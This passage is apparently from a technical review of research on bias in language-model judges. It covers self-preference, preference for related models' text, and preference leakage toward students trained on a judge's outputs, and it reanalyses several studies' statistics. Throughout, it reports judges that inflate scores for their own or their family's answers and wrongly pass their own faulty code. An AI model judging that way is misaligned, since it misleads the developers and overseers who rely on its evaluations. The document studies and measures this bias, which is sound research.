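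$$\text{spurious credit} \approx \beta\,(1 - r)\,\Delta.$$

If the agreement between single raters is 0.28, the standard formula for pooling raters gives a reliability of roughly 0.54 for the average of three. With invented values of $\beta = 0.8$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, the spurious credit is 0.8 × (1 − 0.54) × 0.05, or about 0.018, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two leading models.

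This problem affects the self term most. Noise alone would make strong models seem to favor themselves and weak ones seem to disfavor themselves, which is roughly the regression's result for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B. The family result is less vulnerable to it, because Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet are older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and probably write worse answers, so noise should have hidden Claude 3.5 Sonnet's favoritism toward them instead of creating it.

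The team also replaced the human scores with average scores from one family's judges, after removing that family's own answers and verdicts from the data. GPT and Claude judges still favored other models in their own families. Controlling for answer length changed almost nothing, and the family effect remained positive after the team dropped the weakest models' answers. In an older dataset with ratings from crowd workers, GPT-4 also overrated GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only other GPT model included.

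### Comparing judges on the same answers

A second approach needs no human scores. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family provided one judge and one set of answers to 194 prompts. For each prompt, every judge compared all six pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, the pair counted as a tie.

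Let $P(j,c)$ be the average share of the vote that judge $j$ gives to the answers of family $c$. Each comparison hands out exactly one vote, so a judge's four shares always average 0.5. Each share then splits into three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}.$$

The term $b_c$ is the strength of candidate $c$ as judged by the whole panel, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the amount judge $j$ adds to or subtracts from it. The strengths sum to zero across candidates, and the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero across all candidates for each judge and across all judges for each candidate.

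The obvious way to look for favoritism is to stay within one judge's row and ask whether it gives its own family more than it gives the other three. For family $f$, the other three entries must cancel out $b_f + \gamma_{ff}$, so their average is minus a third of it, and the comparison yields

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff}).$$

This mixes favoritism with strength. A family that writes good answers will seem to have a biased judge, and a weak family's judge will seem fair. Comparing judges on one candidate removes the problem, because $b_f$ is the same for all of them and drops out:

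$$P(f,f) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}.$$

Comparing each judge with the other judges changes the results for Qwen and Yi. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers a share of 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, so the row comparison puts its favoritism at 16 points. But the other judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544, so Qwen's judge added only 7.6 points. Yi's judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, slightly less than it gave the other families on average, so the row comparison shows no favoritism. But the other three judges gave Yi's answers only 0.421, so Yi's judge also added 7.6 points.

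| Family | Share from own judge | Share from other judges | Row comparison (points) | Same-answer lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 16 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0 | 7.6 |

Across the four families, the row comparison had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers, so it mostly measured that strength. The lift on the same answers averaged 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4, and was statistically significant for each family. Awuni and colleagues also varied the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The average lift was positive in all 72 combinations, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The 6.7-point average depended most on Qwen's judge and fell to 3.7 points without it.

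### What else could produce the lift

A judge that guesses at random can seem to favor its family, just as it can seem to favor itself. Yi's answers were the weakest of the four families', scoring 0.421 with the other judges. A Yi judge that guessed would give every family 0.500, so it would show a lift of 7.9 points for Yi. The actual Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, a lift of 7.6 points. A judge can also seem to favor its family because it is better at spotting good answers. Qwen's answers were strong, so if Qwen's judge were better in this way, it would score them higher than the other judges do.

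Guessing can explain only part of Gemma's lift. The other judges gave its answers 0.459, and guessing could raise that only to 0.500, but Gemma's judge gave them 0.543. At least 4.3 of the 8.4 points therefore need some other explanation. The regression in *Play Favorites* guards better against mistaking guessing for self-preference because it gives each judge its own slope $\beta_j$, while the regressions that Awuni and colleagues ran as a check assume that all judges respond to quality equally.

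Three researchers also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The team dropped one of the three under criteria it had set in advance, and the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs. In the 248 of those pairs with complete data, coming from the judge's family multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.45. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed that factor to about 1.47.

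Controlling for the human verdict could not have explained the family effect away in this design. Each answer was scored by all four judges, exactly one of which came from the same family as the model that wrote it, so the human verdict has no correlation with whether the judge and the writer share a family. A more demanding test would check whether a judge's extra votes for its own family go to answers that people also prefer.

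It is also unclear whether the lift includes self-preference. Awuni and colleagues state that no judge scored its own answers, but each family came in a large and a small version, and judges of both sizes scored the same answers. If either version wrote them, one of those runs had models judging their own text. The small judges produced a lift of 4.6 points in one run and 6.6 in another with a more precise version of the models, so the effect does not seem to depend much on size. Still, a cleaner experiment would identify the model that wrote each answer and exclude it from the judges.

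### Family figures that include the judge's own answers

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, measured how often chatbots respond unacceptably to prompts that put children at risk, such as requests for help with gaining a child's trust. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged the responses. The team then checked for favoritism with a regression on 7,489 verdicts, adjusting for how strict each judge is and how often each responding model fails. Adjusting for the responding model serves the same purpose as comparing judges on the same responding model.

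A judge was more lenient toward responses from its own model family. The coefficient was −0.350, which corresponds to about 30% lower odds of an "unacceptable" verdict. A response with a 30% chance of that verdict from an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance from a judge of the same family.

But the regression's result is evidence of self-preference, not of a broader family preference, because the only same-family pairs it includes are models judging themselves. It covers five responding models: the three judges plus Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2. Five models, 500 prompts and three judges make 7,500 verdicts, almost exactly the number in the data. CAREBench also has responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which belong to the same families as two of the judges. Adding them to the regression would have allowed a test of family preference.

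The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues combine judges' preference for their own answers with their preference for answers from their family's other model, but some algebra can separate the two. The eight models are two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. As Ansari and colleagues point out, half of the own-family rankings behind that figure are judges ranking their own answers.

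Call the two models of a family siblings. Let $s$ be how many places higher an answer's author ranks it than the six judges from other families do, and let $t$ be the same for the author's sibling. The family figure is the average of the two. The self-preference figure of 1.22 places compares the author with all seven other judges, one of which is the sibling. If every model counts equally, this gives two equations:

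$$\frac{s + t}{2} = 1.27, \qquad s - \frac{t}{7} = 1.22.$$

The solution is $s \approx 1.39$ for the author and $t \approx 1.16$ for a sibling, so judges ranked a sibling's answer more than a full place higher than outsiders did. As with the self-preference figure, ranking inflates both numbers, here by about 0.32 places. Subtracting that leaves roughly 1.07 for the author and 0.84 for the sibling.

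So, averaged over four families, around four fifths of a judge's preference for its own answers extended to its sibling's. This suggests that swapping one OpenAI judge for another would remove little of the bias. But the two GPT judges had by far the strongest self-preference, so they may also account for much of the average sibling effect. Siblings could also agree on a real strength that the other judges miss.

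### Code tests and medical checklists

Pombal and colleagues measured the two effects separately, calculating one ratio for a judge's own failed outputs and a family ratio for failed outputs from other models in its family. On LiveCodeBench, the family ratio was 11.91 for GPT-5 and 8.95 for GPT-oss-120B. It was between 1.6 and 1.7 for the two Claude judges, 1.20 for both Llama 4 judges, and close to 1 for the two larger Gemma models.

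The OpenAI family has only two members in this study, so each one's family ratio is simply how it treated the other. That makes it possible to apply the same-answer comparison to them:

| Judge | Leniency toward GPT-5's failures | Leniency toward GPT-oss-120B's failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.95 | 5.97 |

GPT-oss-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's faulty code than toward its own. Both judges were more lenient toward GPT-5's failures, one by a factor of 1.7 and the other by 1.5. If leniency depended only on how lenient the judge is in general and how the writer's code affects all judges, the table's two diagonals would have the same product. The products are about 120 and 107, so judging its own code made a model only about 6% more lenient than those two factors predict. Nearly all of GPT-5's apparent preference for its own code over its relative's therefore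 comes from how GPT-5's code affects both judges, perhaps because its bugs are harder to find.

The large gap between OpenAI's models and everyone else's still needs explaining. Family preference could cause it, but so could a set of failures that any judge would find hard to catch. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often the Claude judges passed the same faulty code from GPT-5, and the family ratio doesn't include that comparison.

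Pombal and colleagues report a result for every pair of judge and model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, each with yes-or-no criteria. The reference judgment is a majority vote of five models, one from each family. Each result is how far the judge's score for the model is above or below the reference on a 100-point scale, minus that judge's average deviation.

Llama and Qwen judges overrated Gemma 3 4B about as much as Gemma judges did. The two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points, the two Llama judges by 3.2 and 3.3, and the two smaller Qwen judges by 4.1 and 4.9. Weaker judges in general seem to have overrated this model, whatever family they belong to. Pombal and colleagues instead read this matrix as showing family effects, because Gemma judges overrate other Gemma models, and Gemma 3 4B in particular.

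The OpenAI pair shows no clear family preference on HealthBench either. GPT-oss-120B underrated GPT-5 by 2.0 points, while the two Claude judges overrated it by 1.0 and 1.9. GPT-oss-120B would appear to favor GPT-5 if compared with the small Gemma and Qwen judges, which underrated GPT-5 by 6 to 13 points. The choice of comparison judges can therefore affect whether a study finds family preference, and judges of similar skill make the fairest comparison.

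### Is a shared name what matters?

Sorting models into families by company is convenient, but models from different companies can have a common origin. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) looked at this among multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote captions for 4,500 images, and all twelve scored the 54,000 captions. The team standardized the scores first by judge and then by writer, so a positive result means a judge rated a writer's captions higher than the whole panel did.

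Four of the twelve models use a version of Qwen as their language component, though not all four come from Alibaba. Excluding cases where a model judged its own captions, these four form 12 judge-writer pairs, and 9 of the 12 results were positive. Twelve coin flips would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time, so the count is weak evidence by itself. However, it was the second highest among all 495 possible groups of four models.

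LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, also scored the captions of two of its successors 1.30 and 1.40 standard deviations above the panel average. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT, reuses the component of LLaVA-1.5 that links images to text and some of its training data. These figures are relative, so they don't show how many points a successor gained. The analysis also has no human scores, so it can't rule out that the gap comes from differences in how well the judges assess captions.

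In the same data, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favor each other, though they come from different companies and have no documented link. Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favor models that are functionally similar to them, which could explain such cases. On that view, having the same maker is only one reason two models might behave alike.

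If the bias depends on similarity, a judge from another company is not necessarily neutral. Most of the estimates above would also be too low, because they use "unrelated" models as the baseline, and some of those may resemble the judge.

It is less clear which kind of similarity matters. Awuni and colleagues used numerical representations of meaning and broad style to measure how similar a judge's style was to that of the text it was judging. This similarity did not predict the verdicts, and the family effect remained after controlling for it. But their measure misses surface habits such as bullet points and hedging. The extra votes for models of the judge's own family were much more closely tied to how predictable the text was to the judge.

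## Why a judge favors related text: recognition or familiarity

Judges usually see answers without names, so if they favor their own writing or a related model's, they must be responding to something in the text. One explanation is *recognition*, in which the judge can tell that it wrote an answer and therefore scores it higher. The other is *familiarity*, in which the judge gives higher scores to text it finds easy to predict, whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually the easiest. Of the two, only familiarity would explain preference leakage when a teacher model judges its student, because the teacher will find the student's answers familiar but did not write them.

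### The case for recognition

The recognition explanation goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each summarized 1,000 news articles from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSUM. Each model then received its own summary paired with one by another model or a human and answered, in separate prompts, which of the two it had written and which it preferred. Its recognition and preference scores are the probabilities it gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of the pair. "Recognition" here means only that a model picks out its own text more often than chance, and doesn't imply that the model has a concept of itself.

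GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The other two were close to guessing, and GPT-3.5 scored slightly below 0.5 on CNN. GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own summaries, but three models can't establish a correlation. The team therefore changed recognition directly, by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the authorship question with pairs from 500 articles and testing them on other articles. As controls, they trained copies on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer. These are some of the GPT-3.5 results on CNN summaries:

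| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | Training articles | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (no fine-tuning) | none | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| its own summary | CNN | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| its own summary | XSUM | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| the longer summary | CNN | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| the summary with more vowels | CNN | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Preference rose almost linearly with recognition, even when the training articles came from the other dataset. Llama 2's results were more erratic. For example, its recognition score on XSUM fell from 0.514 to 0.454 after training on 500 XSUM articles.

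Panickssery and colleagues took the controls as reassurance, since those models fall on the same line, but the models may have just carried over a habit from training. GPT-3.5 learned nothing about authorship from training on length, yet its scores on both the authorship question and the preference question dropped below 0.2. It most likely kept picking the longer summary whatever the prompt asked, which would be an easy habit to carry over because both prompts show an article and two summaries and ask for "1" or "2". A model trained to pick its own summary could likewise have kept picking it when asked for a preference, in which case the straight line is weak evidence about judges without such training. Panickssery and colleagues present their results only as initial evidence for a causal link.

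### What the reanalysis left

Roytburg and colleagues later applied their matched control to this summarization experiment, which had given rise to the recognition explanation. GPT-5 decided which summary in each pair was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own losing summaries between 46.8% and 50.0% of the time. They chose other models' losing summaries even more often, so no self-preference remained. The surplus was negative in all four combinations of judge and dataset, from −17.8 to −22.8 points.

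The sign may be negative only because the controls' summaries were better. The reanalysis removes the effect that recognition was supposed to explain on these two datasets, but it covers only the judges without the fine-tuning and doesn't test whether stronger recognition would create such an effect.

### Claiming the better text

Recognition and preference could also be correlated because a model's preference affects which text it claims as its own. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on summaries, conversation, safety questions and code, and found that models tend to claim whichever text they think is better. Models were more accurate at identifying their own text the further they ranked above the other writer in the Chatbot Arena ratings, and they did worse than chance against much stronger writers. In pairwise tests, how often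 a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it identified that text as its own.

This fits the older results, in which Llama 2 could not tell its own summaries from those of either GPT model. But it doesn't explain all recognition. The team's fitted line put 21 of 23 model configurations above chance in the main pairwise format, 17 of them clearly, when the other writer had the same rating.

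St. Amand and colleagues also trained three judges on authorship and then had them rank answers on AlpacaEval, a task that resembles the training less than choosing between "1" and "2" does. In the most effective setting, GPT-oss-20B moved its own answers up by 0.76 places and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model moved its own up by 0.45. The third judge, Llama 3.1 8B, moved its own answers down in five of seven training conditions. When the team instead trained GPT-oss-20B to claim Qwen's text as its own, the model moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places.

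That last result is the best evidence that a judge favors text it takes to be its own. But the judge may have learned only to choose text that reads like Qwen's, regardless of who it thinks wrote it. A useful control would train the same judge to identify Qwen's text as Qwen's rather than as its own. If the judge still favored Qwen's answers more after this training, the shift could be explained without assuming that it favors text it believes it wrote.

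Researchers can also test recognition by editing the answers, which needs no training. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) used multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each answer came with written reasoning. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference. The edits changed verdicts more when the judge had written the answer than when another model had.

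The familiarity explanation also predicts that. Swapping in a synonym the model would not have chosen makes its text less predictable, especially to that model, and some detectors of machine-written text rely on this effect.

In the next edit, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in its own words. If either recognition or familiarity explained the bias, the judge's preference for its own wrong answer should have shrunk, but it grew. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, with the differences in wording gone, the judge favored the answer it agreed with. They call this *shared belief*, and it can occur without the judge recognizing its own text or favoring predictable prose.

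### Measuring familiarity

Language models assign a probability to each possible next token, so familiarity is something one can measure. Feed a judge an existing answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, and record the probability it gave each token before seeing it. The *per-token log-probability* is the average of the logarithms, and *perplexity* is the same quantity on a different scale:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{-\ell}.$$

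Suppose a judge gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.16, the average log-probability is −0.61, and the perplexity is 1.84. If a second judge gives the same tokens half those probabilities, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.2, the average is −1.30 and the perplexity is 3.68, twice as high. Perplexity therefore depends on the model as well as the text, and a lower value means the text is more familiar to that model.

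Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the familiarity explanation on Chatbot Arena conversations, using visitors' votes as the reference judgment. They first measured self-preference in eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes for a rival's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that a language model can't see physical objects, while the human voter preferred GPT-3.5's, which just listed the items.

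The team then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, and compared how often judges and people chose each one. They tested only six open models, because OpenAI's models did not provide the necessary probabilities. Four of the six (Koala, an OpenAssistant model and two sizes of Vicuna) favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, whether the judge had written one of the answers made little difference once perplexity was similar, which suggests that authorship adds little beyond familiarity. Llama 2 and Llama 3 judges also responded to perplexity more than people did, though they judged only other models' answers.

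GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges, but it is one of the two for which nobody could check the familiarity explanation. The OpenAssistant model strongly favored predictable text, so its own answers should have benefited if familiarity alone explained self-preference. Instead, it underrated them by the team's measure. Perhaps other flaws in those answers outweighed their familiarity, or perhaps the measure penalizes weak writers, since a judge that often and rightly votes against its own answers will also do so in some cases where people disagree with its vote.

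If judges favor related text because it is familiar, they should also favor model-written text in general, since models write more like one another than like people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments on "AI-AI bias", found this general preference but no detectable extra preference for the selecting model's own text.

### From the judge's own text to its family's

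Awuni and colleagues extended the measurement to models from the same family, using a panel of four families. For each answer, they recorded the judge's per-token log-probability over the first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from the others. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, or typical token probabilities of about one half and one quarter.

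They then added the difference in log-probability between the two answers to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. The coefficient for belonging to the judge's family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In terms of odds, the advantage of an answer from the judge's family fell from 35% to 12%, which was still statistically significant.

The regression shows that part of the family advantage goes along with predictability, but not that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Suppose the models in a family share a habit from their training data, such as opening with a one-line summary, and their judges reward it. The habit also makes the text predictable to those judges, so adding log-probability to the regression would shrink the family coefficient even if predictability had no influence on any verdict. Almost any measure that separates a family's text from everyone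 else's could have some of the same effect.

The percentage is also hard to interpret. Adding a predictor to a logistic regression changes the scale of the other coefficients, sometimes even when the predictor is unrelated to family, so the fall from 0.299 to 0.116 doesn't show what share of the effect familiarity explains. The remaining 0.116 is also an unreliable estimate of what familiarity leaves unexplained, because 400 characters give only a rough measure of how familiar a long answer is. As Awuni and colleagues point out, a causal test would vary how predictable answers are to the judge while keeping their quality fixed.

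Pombal and colleagues checked both explanations on the same verdicts from nine open judges. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, as measured by perplexity, this ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench (where a majority vote of five models decides what counts as a failure). Matching roughly for perplexity therefore did not remove self-preference on code.

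Recognition made a larger difference. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Perceived quality could explain this gap without recognition, because models are more likely to identify text as their own when they rate it highly. A judge that misses a bug will overrate the code, and may both pass it and identify it as its own.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

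Labels offer a cleaner test because they can change what a judge is told about authorship without changing the text. Panickssery and colleagues tried this on a small scale. GPT-4's preference score for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and fell to 0.32 when the labels were swapped. On CNN, the swap made little difference (0.94 against 0.89), and it had no effect on Llama 2 on either dataset.

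Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the judge's wording from the experiment altogether. Ten recent models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Since the sentences came from the list, no model could leave its style in them. A simple classifier still identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

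Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but good selections tended to get high scores from all the judges. After adjusting for this and for each judge's severity, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on each quality to two neighboring scores. Judges that lean in opposite directions can average out to near zero, and a further analysis of all ten found large differences between them.

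Next, the team paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and showed each one under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model".

| Who made the selection | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| the judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the score by about 0.43 points regardless of who had actually made the selection, so a judge's belief about authorship is enough to shift its score, whether or not the belief is true. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores.

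However, the near-identical rows of the table are not evidence that real authorship is irrelevant. The team matched the pairs on the judge's own unlabeled scores, so any favoritism in those scores was already built into the match. The unlabeled experiment is also weak evidence against familiarity, contrary to what Chae and colleagues suggest. They did not measure perplexity, and a shuffled list of someone else's sentences may be no more predictable to the model that picked them.

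Labels can also affect scores through what a judge associates with models in general. When the team repeated the experiment with research proposals rewritten into a common style, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. A real model name also brings in that model's reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found that the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model had written the text.

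Answers in ordinary judging don't have author labels, so recognition can affect scores only if judges guess who wrote each answer and act on the guess. The medical rankings of Ansari and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. If failure to recognize their own answers had limited the judges' self-preference, revealing which model wrote each answer should have increased it. Instead, self-preference fell by about 8%. The judges might already have recognized their own answers, but recognition has proved hard elsewhere, so it seems more likely that most of this bias doesn't depend on knowing the author.

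### What follows for a student

A student model trained on the judge's text can help test whether bias requires recognition. If it does, and the judge can tell its own answers from the student's, the student should get no extra credit. The student would benefit only when the judge mistook the student's answers for its own, which is a reason to measure directly how well the judge recognizes its students. A student of a model related to the judge should benefit even less, unless the judge treats text from the whole model family as its own.

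Familiarity predicts inflated scores even if the judge never makes that mistake. Let $s$ be the distribution of the student's answers to a prompt and $p_J$ the judge's. The average log-probability that the judge gives the student's answers is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}[\log p_J(y \mid x)] = -H(s) - \text{KL}(s \,\|\, p_J).$$

The divergence $\text{KL}(s \,\|\, p_J)$ measures how far the student's writing is from the judge's, and is zero when the two distributions match. Imitating the judge's answers should reduce this divergence, making the student's text more predictable to the judge. The entropy $H(s)$ measures how varied the student's answers are. Relying on stock answers lowers the entropy, so a student can become more predictable without writing any more like the judge. If judges favor text because it is predictable to them, the bias should increase with the amount of imitation, extend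 to students of models related to the judge, and persist when all names are removed.

Shared belief would produce a different pattern from recognition or familiarity. A student that has learned its teacher's mistakes will repeat them, and the teacher will mark them correct. The student would then gain most on questions the teacher gets wrong, and rewriting its answers in another style would not reduce the bias. To separate the three explanations, an experimenter would need students whose answers the judge finds predictable, correctly identifies as another model's, and disagrees with. If the judge still inflated their scores, familiarity would be the best remaining explanation.

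## Preference leakage: how judges score models trained on related models' text

The main experiment on students comes from Li and colleagues, who gave preference leakage its name. By their definition, it occurs when a judge $J$ that is related to the teacher scores the student's answers $y$ higher than an unrelated judge $J'$ of similar ability would:

$$\mathbb{E}[S_J(y)] > \mathbb{E}[S_{J'}(y)].$$

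The cause must also be something other than quality, such as a style, layout or wording that the student picked up from its teacher. Both judges score the same answers, so the student's real quality is the same on both sides of the inequality. However, a judge that is simply more lenient would satisfy the inequality for any student. The experiment avoids this problem by making each judge choose between two students.

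### Six students and three judges

Three models served as both teachers and judges: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, to imitate each teacher's answers separately, which produced six students. The researchers started from the base versions, which had no chat training, because a chat version might already have picked up habits from some other model's text.

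For each base model, the team paired the three students with one another. All three judges compared the two students in each pair on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. The students in a pair share a base model, prompts and training recipe, and differ only in their teacher. For each pair, one of the judges taught neither student.

### The preference leakage score

Let student $a$ have learned from judge $A$ and student $b$ from judge $B$, and let $W_A(a)$ be the win rate that judge $A$ gives student $a$ in their match. The *preference leakage score* measures how far each student's win rate from its own teacher lies above its average from the two judges, as a fraction of that average:

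$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_A(a) - m_a}{m_a} + \frac{W_B(b) - m_b}{m_b}\right], \qquad m_a = \frac{W_A(a) + W_B(a)}{2}, \quad m_b = \frac{W_A(b) + W_B(b)}{2}.$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that judge A gives student $a$ 60% and judge B gives it 45%. The average is 52.5%, and 60% is 14.3% above that. If there are no ties, student $b$ gets 40% from judge A and 55% from judge B. Its average is 47.5%, and 55% is 15.8% above that. The score is the mean of 14.3% and 15.8%, or about 15%.

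It is no accident that 15 is also the number of points by which student $a$'s win rate changes when one judge replaces the other. Call that swing $s$, and write $m$ for $m_a$. Without ties, the formula reduces to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{s}{4m(1-m)}.$$

When the students are evenly matched ($m = 0.5$), the divisor is 1 and the score equals the swing. In lopsided matches, the score is larger than the swing. If one student wins 80% of the time on average, the divisor is 0.64, and a 10-point swing produces a score of 15.6%.

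### Results for the main pairs

| Teachers, also the judges | Students | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Mistral-7B | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Mistral-7B | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
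| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | Qwen-2.5-14B | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |

A swing of this size can change which model wins. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a 55.1% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same answers 36.8%. A developer comparing the two sets of training data would therefore conclude that GPT-4o's was better if GPT-4o was the judge, and that Gemini's was better if Gemini was.

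The four large scores on Arena-Hard are statistically significant in a test that resamples the prompts, but the two for GPT-4o and Llama are not. That test gives a score of 7.4% for the Mistral students trained on text from Llama and Gemini, while the main table gives 13.1%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the AlpacaEval scores for the Mistral students by less than three points. The Arena-Hard scores changed more, and the one for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. The effect also appeared in Chinese, with Qwen-3-8B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges. The score was 12.3% on a Chinese version of AlpacaEval and 51.8% on a Chinese version of Arena-Hard.

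Ties make some of the Arena-Hard figures look larger than they should. Judges may declare a tie on that benchmark, but the score counts only outright wins. On the first Mistral pair, GPT-4o preferred its own student in 38.4% of comparisons and Gemini's in 27.0%, and declared a tie in 34.6%. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in 18.2% and its own in 42.0%, and declared a tie in 39.8%. With so many ties, all the win rates are low, and dividing by a low average magnifies the differences. If a tie counts as half a win for each student, GPT-4o's student scores 55.7% with GPT-4o as judge and 38.1% with Gemini. The difference of 17.6 points is nearly the same as on AlpacaEval.

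With ties counted as half a win, the average swing over the six pairs is nearly the same on Arena-Hard (12.1 points) and AlpacaEval (12.3 points). Li and colleagues note that the scores are generally higher on Arena-Hard and suggest that its harder questions may be responsible, but there is no such difference to explain when ties are counted this way.

Ties can also hide a swing between judges. In the Arena-Hard comparison of the Qwen students of GPT-4o and Llama, Llama judged 51.8% of the prompts to be ties, and GPT-4o only 29.6%. Llama therefore gave both students fewer wins, so the two halves of the formula nearly cancelled and the score was 1.0%. If a tie counts as half a win, GPT-4o's student scores 72.2% with GPT-4o as judge and 64.9% with Llama, a swing of 7.3 points.

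### Which judge is wrong?

Suppose people would give student $a$ a win rate of $h$, judge A adds $e_A$ points for its own student, and judge B adds $e_B$ for its own. Judge A then reports $h + e_A$ and judge B reports $h - e_B$, so the swing is

$$s = (h + e_A) - (h - e_B) = e_A + e_B.$$

The human win rate cancels out, leaving only the sum of the two judges' errors. An 18-point swing could come from two judges that are each off by 9 points, or from one that is off by 18 while the other matches the human win rate exactly.

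Errors that both judges make in the same direction also cancel out in the score. If two judges like the same habits of style, they will favor the same student and the score will be near zero, however much people disagree with them. This may be what happened with GPT-4o and Llama, whose win rates were never more than 7.2 points apart over the six AlpacaEval pairs. The near-zero scores show that these two judges agree, but they don't rule out that one or both overrate their own students.

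The judge that taught neither student provides a partial check. The table shows how much higher each judge scored its own student on AlpacaEval than the uninvolved judge did.

| Judge | Rival's teacher | Uninvolved judge | Extra for own Mistral student (points) | Extra for own Qwen student (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 3.3 | +5.6 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 | −4.2 | −1.8 |
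| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | +5.5 | +4.0 |
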